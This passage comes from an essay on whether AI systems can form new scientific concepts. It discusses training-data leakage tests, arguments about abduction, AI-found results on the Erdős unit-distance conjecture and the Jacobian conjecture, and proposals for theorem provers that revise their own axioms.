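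A success would raise the opposite doubt, that modern text had slipped into the training data. Old books can have wrong dates or new introductions. 张 reports that a model with a 1930 cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should be less probable. On average they are, but the probability starts to fall shortly before the cutoff and continues to fall after it. A measure like this can detect a large leak, but it could easily miss a single paragraph about curved space, which might be enough to spoil the test.

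In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis that would explain what one knows. His example is general relativity. He argues that Einstein had too little data to infer the theory from and could not have deduced it, because its principles were the premises for his other deductions, so he must have reached it by abduction. Zahavy thinks an AI system would need a realistic simulation of the physical world in which to try out ideas before it could do the same.

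His account of Einstein is plausible, but the claim about language models does not follow from it. A language model can propose a hypothesis whenever someone asks for one, and even Hla's small model did so. Language models may be much worse than Einstein at identifying which hypotheses deserve ten years of work. That would be a serious weakness, but one of degree, and better training might reduce it.

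### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have already gone well beyond what people knew. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with one-unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about two pairs per point. If the grid is shrunk until points that were five spacings apart are one unit apart, each point has twelve such neighbours, because a step of three spacings across and four up also covers a distance of five. That gives about six pairs per point. Larger grids allow better choices, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and the model found one that does.

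Two months later, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that move points around using only addition and multiplication. For instance, the rule that replaces (*x*, *y*) with (*x*, *y* + *x*²) is easy to undo by subtracting *x*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks the region around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same type can always undo the first. Fable's counterexample is a rule in three dimensions that meets this condition but can't be undone. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

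These results make it hard to argue that AI systems only repeat what they have read. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) take them as evidence against any fundamental limit on AI creativity. They point out that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample was obscure at first, but mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation and generalised it.

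It is less clear whether the systems formed new concepts. 张 reports that Mullainathan regards the Erdős result as a real conceptual advance. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions, but also drew on ideas already in the literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's. If he is right, an AI system can form new concepts when it needs them to solve a problem. But this system did not have to question the concepts in the problem itself, since "point" and "distance" meant the same in the disproof as they had when Erdős stated the conjecture in 1946.

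Mathematicians sometimes have to revise the terms of a problem. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* gives a famous example. Leonhard Euler had noticed that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A computer can verify this counterexample at once, but the calculation alone does not determine whether to say that a picture frame is not the sort of solid Euler meant, or to keep the frame and include the number of holes in the formula. Mathematicians eventually found the second choice more fruitful, because holes matter in many other problems.

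Proofs and counterexamples suit AI systems because a computer or a mathematician can check them. A system can make thousands of attempts and discard those that fail, and developers can reward the successful ones in training. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Judging whether a scheme fits the world is mostly an open-ended task. Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out in 1985 that a proof about a program does not settle whether its scheme fits the world, and a stronger prover does not change that.

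Developers can check some predictions against what happens, such as a forecast of the next day's weather, and train a system on millions of these results. But the orbit experiment shows that a system can do very well on a checkable task while representing its subject badly. Such checks test only the prediction, in terms that someone has already chosen. Nobody has a procedure for verifying that a list of variables is complete, the way a proof checker can verify that a proof is valid.

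Shalyt and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with a theorem prover that works in reverse. Ordinary provers start from fixed axioms and do not revise them. In the proposed system, a language model would invent temporary axioms, a symbolic program would work out their consequences, and the axioms would change if those consequences conflicted with data or other principles. Such a system could test many more candidate theories than a person could. It would still depend on the data it received, so bad axioms could go undetected if a kind of measurement were missing.

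In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI system that had discovered a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. They think one reason is that training pulls language models towards what most experts already believe, whereas a revolutionary idea usually looks wrong to those experts at first. The lack of such discoveries is hard to interpret, though, because people have not found a successor to general relativity either. The remaining theories may be too complicated or too difficult to test for anyone to find at present. They therefore recommend testing AI systems on artificial worlds with hidden laws, or on old problems with the answer withheld. If a system could discover simple theories there but not in real physics, the obstacle might lie in the undiscovered physics.
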